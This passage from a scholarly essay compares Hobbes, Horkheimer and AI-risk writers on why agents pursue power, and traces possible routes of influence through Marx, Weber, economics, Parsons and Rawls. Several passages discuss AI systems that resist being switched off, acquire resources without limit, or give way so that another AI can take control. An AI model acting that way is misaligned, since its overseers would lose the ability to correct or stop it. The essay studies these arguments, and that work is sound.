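Hendrycks may reason like Hobbes without having learned to do so from him, and most of the other resemblances between Hobbes, Horkheimer and the AI writers may also have arisen without influence. It helps to compare the arguments before asking who read whom, because a writer can't have inherited an argument he doesn't make.

| | Hobbes | Horkheimer | AI writers |
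|---|---|---|---|
| What ends are | Whatever a person desires | Things people once judged by reason and now treat as preferences | Whatever goals a system happens to have |
| What power is | Present means to a future apparent good | Mostly control over nature and other people | Means or options that serve many goals |
| Whether rivals are needed | Not for keeping a reserve, but probably for endless growth | Yes, because competition shapes the individual | No, though rivals may add a reason |
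| Self-preservation | A basic drive in the argument about war, a means in the argument about power | The end that remains when reason no longer judges ends | Usually a means |
| Whom the claim covers | All mankind | Bourgeois society, later Western civilisation | Agents with many different goals, human or not |
| What could stop the pursuit | Death; a sovereign reduces the need | A more rational society | Different goals, or costs that are too high |

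Hobbes and the AI writers largely agree in taking an agent's ends as given and treating whatever helps achieve them as power.

### Explaining a way of reasoning and predicting from it

Horkheimer asked how people came to reason only about means, and what they lost as a result. Omohundro and Bostrom assume an agent that is good at reasoning about means and ask what it will do. Their predictions don't confirm his historical explanation and aren't refuted by his disapproval of such reasoning.

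So even if Horkheimer was right about bourgeois society, his claim is little help in deciding whether a chess-playing robot has reason to resist being turned off. It might help explain why people describe the robot as they do. Horkheimer argued in 1936 that philosophers had modelled nature on competitive individuals and then concluded that competition was natural. A follower of his might suspect that writers who imagine a machine as a consistent maximiser have modelled it on the businessman of economic theory. This suspicion is a good reason to check whether machines would be consistent maximisers, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't be. Tarsney addresses that more directly by questioning whether training must produce such agents.

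The arguments also differ over self-preservation, though Hobbes was sometimes closer to the AI writers than *De Cive* suggests. In *De Homine* (1658), he called self-preservation the first good, which, as Angehrn points out in *Selbsterhaltung* (1999), does not mean the highest good. Hobbes reasoned that everyone wants to fare well, and so must want life, health and as much assurance of both for the future as they can get. He added that the pains of life can be so great that people count death as a good. Hobbes thus derives the desire to live from the desire to live well, much as Omohundro derives the robot's resistance to being turned off from its desire to play chess.

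But Hobbes's people want to fare well themselves, while a machine may not care who achieves its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. Jean explains that self-preservation in Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* means preserving an ego, which people formed over history by separating themselves from nature and dominating it. Omohundro's argument and the one in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* don't depend on a desire to go on living for its own sake. Horkheimer's does, because he thought it was the only end people had left.

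Without rivals, Bostrom's superintelligence still gathers resources and Hobbes's household still keeps a reserve, but Horkheimer loses most of his explanation of how people came to live as they do. In 1936 Horkheimer wrote that free competition had taken on "the character of a permanent state of war". The people in this war already had governments, courts and police, so he could not expect Hobbes's sovereign to end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the more rational order he wanted in the 1930s as a socialist planned economy. The AI writers can consider choosing the agent's goals before it exists, a remedy neither philosopher had.

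Angehrn makes the best case that Hobbes and Horkheimer nevertheless describe the same process. He quotes Hobbes's sentence about power and presents the desire it describes as a stage between self-preservation and self-destruction. On his account, people who want to secure future enjoyment put off enjoying things and gather the means to enjoy them later, until the means replace the end. Angehrn draws on the philosopher Robert Spaemann, who argued that ancient moralists thought people live in order to live well, whereas modern thinkers made living well a means of staying alive.

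This describes Horkheimer's individual accurately, but only part of it is in Hobbes. The merchant who buys a second ship is still trying to secure a pleasant life, and would be foolish to give up that life for the ship. Angehrn himself doubts that the reversal is inevitable, and suspects that it happens when people treat self-preservation as an end separate from all other purposes and from everyone else.

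### What Horkheimer took from Hobbes and from others

A line of descent between two writers is documented if a text shows that the later writer used the earlier one. It is plausible if the two probably had contact and their ideas match, but another source would also explain the match. It is unsupported if their ideas only resemble each other.

Horkheimer discussed *Leviathan* and *De Cive*, adopted Hobbes's distinction between freedom of action and freedom of the will, and credited him with raising the problem of ideology. But he did not analyse the passage on power after power, so any influence from that argument must have reached him some other way.

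Karl Marx is the most interesting possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Horkheimer's early essays mention Marx less than one might expect, perhaps for political reasons, but clearly owe him a great deal. Marx made an argument much like Hobbes's in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that competition compels the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". This is the competitive version of the argument, and Macpherson's weaver and the monopolies in *The End of Reason* have to grow for a similar reason.

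Marx had also read Hobbes. In *Capital*, when discussing the price of labour, he quoted the passage from chapter 10 of *Leviathan* that defines a man's worth as his price. Horkheimer might therefore have received Hobbes's argument about power through Marx. Marx's reading of Hobbes and Horkheimer's reading of Marx are both documented, but it is only plausible that Marx took the argument from Hobbes. He cited Hobbes on a different point, and he could see for himself that large factories were driving out small ones.

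A footnote documents Horkheimer's debt to the historian Wilhelm Dilthey, but the debt concerns self-preservation. Horkheimer took from Dilthey a history in which that principle was older than Hobbes. Dilthey had stressed how much seventeenth-century thinkers owed to the Roman Stoics, so the ancient doctrines that Horkheimer left unnamed in 1936 were probably Stoic, at least in part. Horkheimer did not accept Dilthey's wider philosophy. In 1933 he criticised Dilthey's theory of "world views", in which people develop their limited experience into a comprehensive picture of life.

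The sociologist Max Weber's influence on Horkheimer's idea of reason is also documented. In a footnote to *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer compared his subjective and objective reason with the Weber school's functional and substantial rationality. He added that Weber himself did not believe any kind of reason could decide between ends. So Horkheimer knew this conception of reason from a contemporary and did not have to find it in *Leviathan*.

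Horkheimer comes closest to a desire that "ceaseth only in death" when he tells the story of Jacob Fugger refusing to retire, which may also come from Weber. Weber tells it in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), noting that the economist Werner Sombart had already used it. A shared anecdote this unusual is better evidence of borrowing than a shared general idea. Horkheimer could have found the story elsewhere, since it was circulating in German writing on capitalism, but nothing in it suggests that it came from Hobbes.

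Franz Borkenau's *The Transition from the Feudal to the Bourgeois World-Picture* (1934) came too late to be the source of Horkheimer's main criticism of Hobbes. It looks like another obvious source because the Institute published it and it explains early modern philosophy by social change. But Dubiel (1988) notes that Horkheimer wrote *Beginnings of the Bourgeois Philosophy of History* in the late 1920s and already criticised Hobbes there for assuming a constant human nature. Abromeit (2012), in *A Materialist Interpretation of the History of Modern Philosophy*, likewise places the development of Horkheimer's critical theory in 1925–31.

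Borkenau might still have influenced the 1936 claim that philosophers modelled nature on the bourgeois individual. *The Social Foundations of the Mechanistic Philosophy and Manufacture*, a critique by the economist Grossmann, summarises Borkenau as arguing that people's image of nature changes along with their image of the world in general. Horkheimer certainly knew of this thesis, because he edited the Institut für Sozialforschung's *Zeitschrift für Sozialforschung*, which printed Grossmann's critique in the same volume (1935) as Horkheimer's own *Remarks on Philosophical Anthropology*.

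The link is therefore plausible, but the influence could have run the other way, or both men could have drawn on the same Marxist writers. Tashjean (1984) reports that Borkenau credited Otto Bauer, Abram Deborin and, above all, Georg Lukács as inspirations. Borkenau never belonged to the Institute's inner circle, and he added his references to manufacture only after criticism from its members.

Any idea of restless desire in Horkheimer's work could have come from Arthur Schopenhauer rather than Hobbes. Horkheimer called Schopenhauer his first philosophical role model. Schopenhauer thought that satisfying one desire only makes way for another, which is close to Hobbes's account of felicity, although Schopenhauer concluded that life is mostly suffering.

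### A route through economics

If Hobbes's argument about power reached the AI writers, it most likely did so through the utilitarians, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, and then through economics to the utility theory that Omohundro used. There is good evidence of contact between thinkers at most of these steps, but this does not show that they passed on the argument about power.

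| Link | Contact | Transmission of the argument about power |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes to the utilitarians | Documented | Plausible for James Mill |
| Jeremy Bentham to W. S. Jevons | Documented | Unsupported |
| Earlier economists to von Neumann and Morgenstern | Documented | Unsupported |
| Von Neumann to Omohundro | Documented | Unsupported |

The philosopher James Mill, Bentham's ally, defended Hobbes in print, and another member of their circle, William Molesworth, edited Hobbes's collected works. In his *Essay on Government* (1820), Mill argued that much of what people want depends on what others do, so they want power to ensure that others do as they wish. He concluded that the desire for power has no limit, because there is no limit to how many people's services might be useful. This closely resembles Hobbes's argument and may well come from him. Mill used it to argue that rulers need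 representatives to check them, which made it part of the theory of government.

Economists took a different idea from the utilitarians, Bentham's proposal to measure pleasures and pains. Jevons built on it in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), arguing that each additional unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the last. A hungry man values his first loaf highly, his second less and his tenth hardly at all. If anything, this makes endless acquisition harder to explain.

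In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern no longer needed to define utility as pleasure, since their utility numbers can represent preferences of any kind. They also mentioned a predecessor outside moral philosophy, the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who had used the declining value of extra money to solve a puzzle about gambling. So the practice of weighting utilities by probabilities has a history that does not depend on Hobbes.

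Von Neumann and Morgenstern distinguished Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, from people who have to deal with one another. Crusoe only needs to find the best plan for his situation, but a trader cannot do this because the result also depends on what other traders decide. They developed game theory for such cases. Omohundro relied on utility theory, which applies to both Crusoe and the trader. So even if some of Hobbes's thought reached Omohundro through economics, the argument that depends on rivals did not.

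Utility theory does not by itself imply even the modest conclusion that insecurity gives people reason to hold more. Suppose a household has an income of 10 this year and is equally likely to have 5 or 15 next year. It cares equally about both years, and savings earn no interest. If its utility is the logarithm of what it consumes, it does best to save about 1.1. It would save nothing if it were certain to get 10 next year, so it saves because of the risk.

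Now suppose that its utility from consuming an amount *c* is 20*c* − *c*²/2. Each extra unit is again worth less than the one before, and the household still dislikes risk. Yet it does best to save nothing, because the chance of a good year exactly offsets the chance of a bad one. Both households satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In 1968, the economist Hayne Leland examined why such households differ. For risk to increase saving, the value of an extra unit must fall quickly when people have little and more slowly when they have plenty. Economists can therefore state Hobbes's argument in terms of utility, but they have to add this assumption, which the theory does not supply.

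### Parsons and Rawls on general-purpose means

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons drew directly on Hobbes. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), he quoted Hobbes's definition of power and used it to set out what he called the problem of order. He argued that if people have unrelated ends and reason only about means, they will all want other people's services. Those services are limited, so one person's command of them leaves less for others. People will then turn to force and fraud unless something restrains them.

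Parsons thought Hobbes's solution asked too much of people who reason only about their own immediate situation, because they would have to see that submitting to a sovereign benefits everyone. He argued instead that shared norms hold societies together. This is close to Horkheimer's complaint about reason that cannot judge ends, though Parsons had more faith in existing societies. One step in Parsons's reasoning depends on Hobbes's definition, and this kind of evidence of descent is missing for Omohundro and Bostrom. Parsons may have influenced other writers they drew on, but that is conjecture.

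John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) comes closer to the AI argument. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, social position or aims in life. They can still choose because rational people want some things whatever else they want. He called these things primary goods and included rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the basis of self-respect. Turner and colleagues also ask which situations are useful on average across many possible goals, though in their work it is an observer who does not know the agent's goal.

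Rawls knew Hobbes well but did not rely on him here. He treated Locke, Rousseau and Kant as the main figures in the social contract tradition and remarked that *Leviathan* raises special problems. He cited a tradition that includes Aristotle for the idea that a person's good is what it would be rational for them to want. Bostrom, as a philosopher, may have had primary goods in mind, but his argument doesn't require them.

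Critics of Rawls soon objected that primary goods are not equally useful for every conception of a good life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this argument in 1973, and Gallow later made it in a different form. Extra income is more useful to someone who wants to travel than to someone whose ideal is a simple life in a close community. Rawls could reply that he needed the goods only to compare people's shares fairly. The objection is harder to answer for a writer who wants to predict behaviour, since an agent may have a goal that extra resources hardly help.

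### Older ideas of self-preservation and the principle of inertia

The idea of self-preservation has a common source in the Stoics, long before Hobbes. Angehrn cites an ancient report that Chrysippus, a Greek Stoic of the third century BC, thought every animal's first impulse was towards its own constitution and its awareness of that constitution. Cicero wrote that every living thing loves itself and tries from birth to preserve itself. The idea also survived outside Stoicism, for example in Augustine, who thought all living things love existence and shrink from losing it.

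The Stoics help to explain why Hobbes, Spinoza and Horkheimer all discussed self-preservation, but they do not explain "power after power". They taught that a wise person can live well without wealth or office. Someone who accepted Cicero's sentence could live like a monk, so the Stoics had little reason to conclude that self-preservation requires more and more power.

Hans Blumenberg, a German philosopher and historian of ideas, denied that a revival of Stoicism could explain even the modern idea of self-preservation. In his essay *Self-Preservation and Inertia*, he connected that idea with the new physics. Medieval theologians held that God had to keep the world in existence at every moment. According to the principle of inertia, a body stays at rest or keeps moving unless something acts on it, so its motion needs no further cause. Angehrn notes that Descartes and Hobbes took this principle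 from Galileo, and that Hobbes also described life as continual motion, the circulation of the blood.

Inertia fits Hobbes's denial of a highest good quite well. In Aristotle's physics a stone falls to its natural place and rests there, but in Galileo's physics bodies have no such place. Similarly, Hobbes's people have no good in which their desire can rest. But inertia does not fit his claim about insecurity, because a moving body keeps its speed without acquiring more, while people in chapter 11 will lose what they have unless they add to it. So even if Blumenberg was right about self-preservation, he did not explain the step that leads to the endless pursuit of power.

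Dieter Henrich, another German philosopher, answered Blumenberg with an account that begins from self-consciousness. As Angehrn summarises it, the modern self is aware of itself but also knows that it depends on a ground it did not create. His account corrects the comparison with inertia, since a moving stone is not aware of anything. It also recalls Chrysippus, who held that animals are aware of their own constitution. But Henrich's reply makes little difference to the question about power, because a chess-playing machine can have reason to keep running whether or not it is conscious, and people can be fully aware of themselves without wanting more than they have.

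Blumenberg's wider history bears more directly on insecurity. Plagne (2017), in *Hans Blumenberg's Anthropology of Instrumental Reason*, explains that Blumenberg thought people at the end of the Middle Ages had lost confidence that the world was arranged for their benefit. They responded with what he called self-assertion, a programme of deciding for themselves how to deal with reality. Blumenberg distinguished this from biological self-preservation. Plagne argues that the distinction begins to blur, because Blumenberg also thought that human beings were poorly equipped by nature and had always needed tools. In his account, people first recognised their situation in the modern age.

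Plagne presents this as a complete reversal of Horkheimer and Adorno's critique, since Blumenberg welcomed the instrumental attitude to nature that they deplored. Blumenberg's account also gives Hobbes's argument a background other than market society, because people in any society have reason to secure their own supplies if nature makes no special provision for them. Hobbes would then be an early writer to draw a conclusion that anyone who had lost confidence in nature's provision could have drawn. But Blumenberg's history explains only why people wanted control over an unreliable world. It does not explain why they would always want more, since a household with four stores of food may already have enough control.

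### Whether several writers could have found the argument independently

The reasoning is simple enough that people can arrive at it independently. A farmer who has lived through one bad harvest can see the use of a reserve without reading philosophy. To reach the competitive version, the farmer only has to realise that a neighbour may be building a reserve too.

Writers before Hobbes had already made large parts of his argument. Thucydides has the general Alcibiades warn Athens that it cannot simply decide how far to extend its empire, because if it stops ruling others it may fall under their rule. Hobbes knew this speech, since he published a translation of Thucydides in 1629. More than a century before *Leviathan*, Machiavelli wrote in his *Discourses* that people do not think their possessions are secure unless they acquire more, which is very nearly the cause Hobbes gave for the desire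 for power.

Machiavelli also makes it harder to show that Horkheimer drew on Hobbes. Horkheimer wrote a chapter on Machiavelli and quoted the *Discourses* in 1936. If a sentence of Horkheimer's did connect insecurity with acquisition, he could have taken the idea directly from Machiavelli. If Hobbes took it from Machiavelli or Thucydides, he only passed it on.

When two manuscripts share an odd mistake, scholars infer that one scribe probably copied the other or that both used the same faulty manuscript. Copies that share only the correct text may not be closely related. A valid inference is like the correct text, because any careful person can arrive at it. Finding something peculiar to Hobbes in the AI writers' work would help show that they inherited their inference from him.

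The obvious place to look for descent from Hobbes is the gap in his argument, where he moves from needing a reserve of power to needing more without end. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that expansion would take few resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares state precise conditions for theirs. These writers do not repeat Hobbes's gap or his idea of felicity, and their central examples have fixed goals, whereas Hobbes's people keep finding new things to want. Independent discovery therefore explains their agreement with him better than descent does, unless new evidence shows that they drew on him. Parsons quoted the Hobbesian definition he was using, so independent discovery would be a poor explanation in his case.

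### Whether the argument depends on denying a highest good

Hobbes denied that happiness consists in a highest good, an idea whose most important defender among the older moral philosophers was Aristotle. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, nevertheless uses Aristotle to explain why AI systems would acquire instrumental goals. If that explanation works, the AI argument does not depend on Hobbes's view of happiness.

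Fourie begins with the difference between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows according to its own nature, but a bed gets its purpose from its makers and users. Once someone wants a bed, certain things become necessary, such as a stable and roughly level surface. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, because it depends on the end. In the same way, designers and users give an AI system its ends. If they reward it for planning far ahead and then put it where resources are scarce, it may become necessary for the system to acquire resources, even though nobody told it to.

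Fourie also allows for accidents, such as Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market for another purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. An AI system may likewise behave as if it had an instrumental goal because its training, a user's request and where it runs combine in a way nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of such systems, and suggests making the systems plan less far ahead. Shorter planning would also weaken Hobbes's argument, which applies only to people who care about their future desires. In *De Homine* he wrote that even future hunger makes man hungry.

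Hypothetical necessity, however, covers only what an end requires. A carpenter making a bed needs only enough timber for the bed. Aristotle himself argued in the *Politics* that true wealth has a limit because no craft needs an unlimited quantity of tools. He thought people who pursued money without limit had confused living with living well. Fourie's account can therefore explain why an AI system would seek enough power for its task, but not why it would seek more.

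"No highest good" might mean two things. Hobbes meant that people never reach a state in which they want nothing further. The AI argument doesn't need this premise, since Bostrom's agent has the definite goal of making 32 paperclips and may still keep gathering resources to make sure it achieves that goal. The phrase might also mean that reason does not lead every intelligent agent to the same worthwhile end. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies something close to this, and Horkheimer thought modern people had come to believe it.

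The orthogonality thesis matters more to the claim that AI systems would be dangerous than to the claim that they would want resources. If every intelligent agent came to value justice above everything else, each would still need electricity, information and perhaps some influence to bring justice about, so instrumental convergence would still hold. But each would have a reason not to take these things from people who had a right to them.
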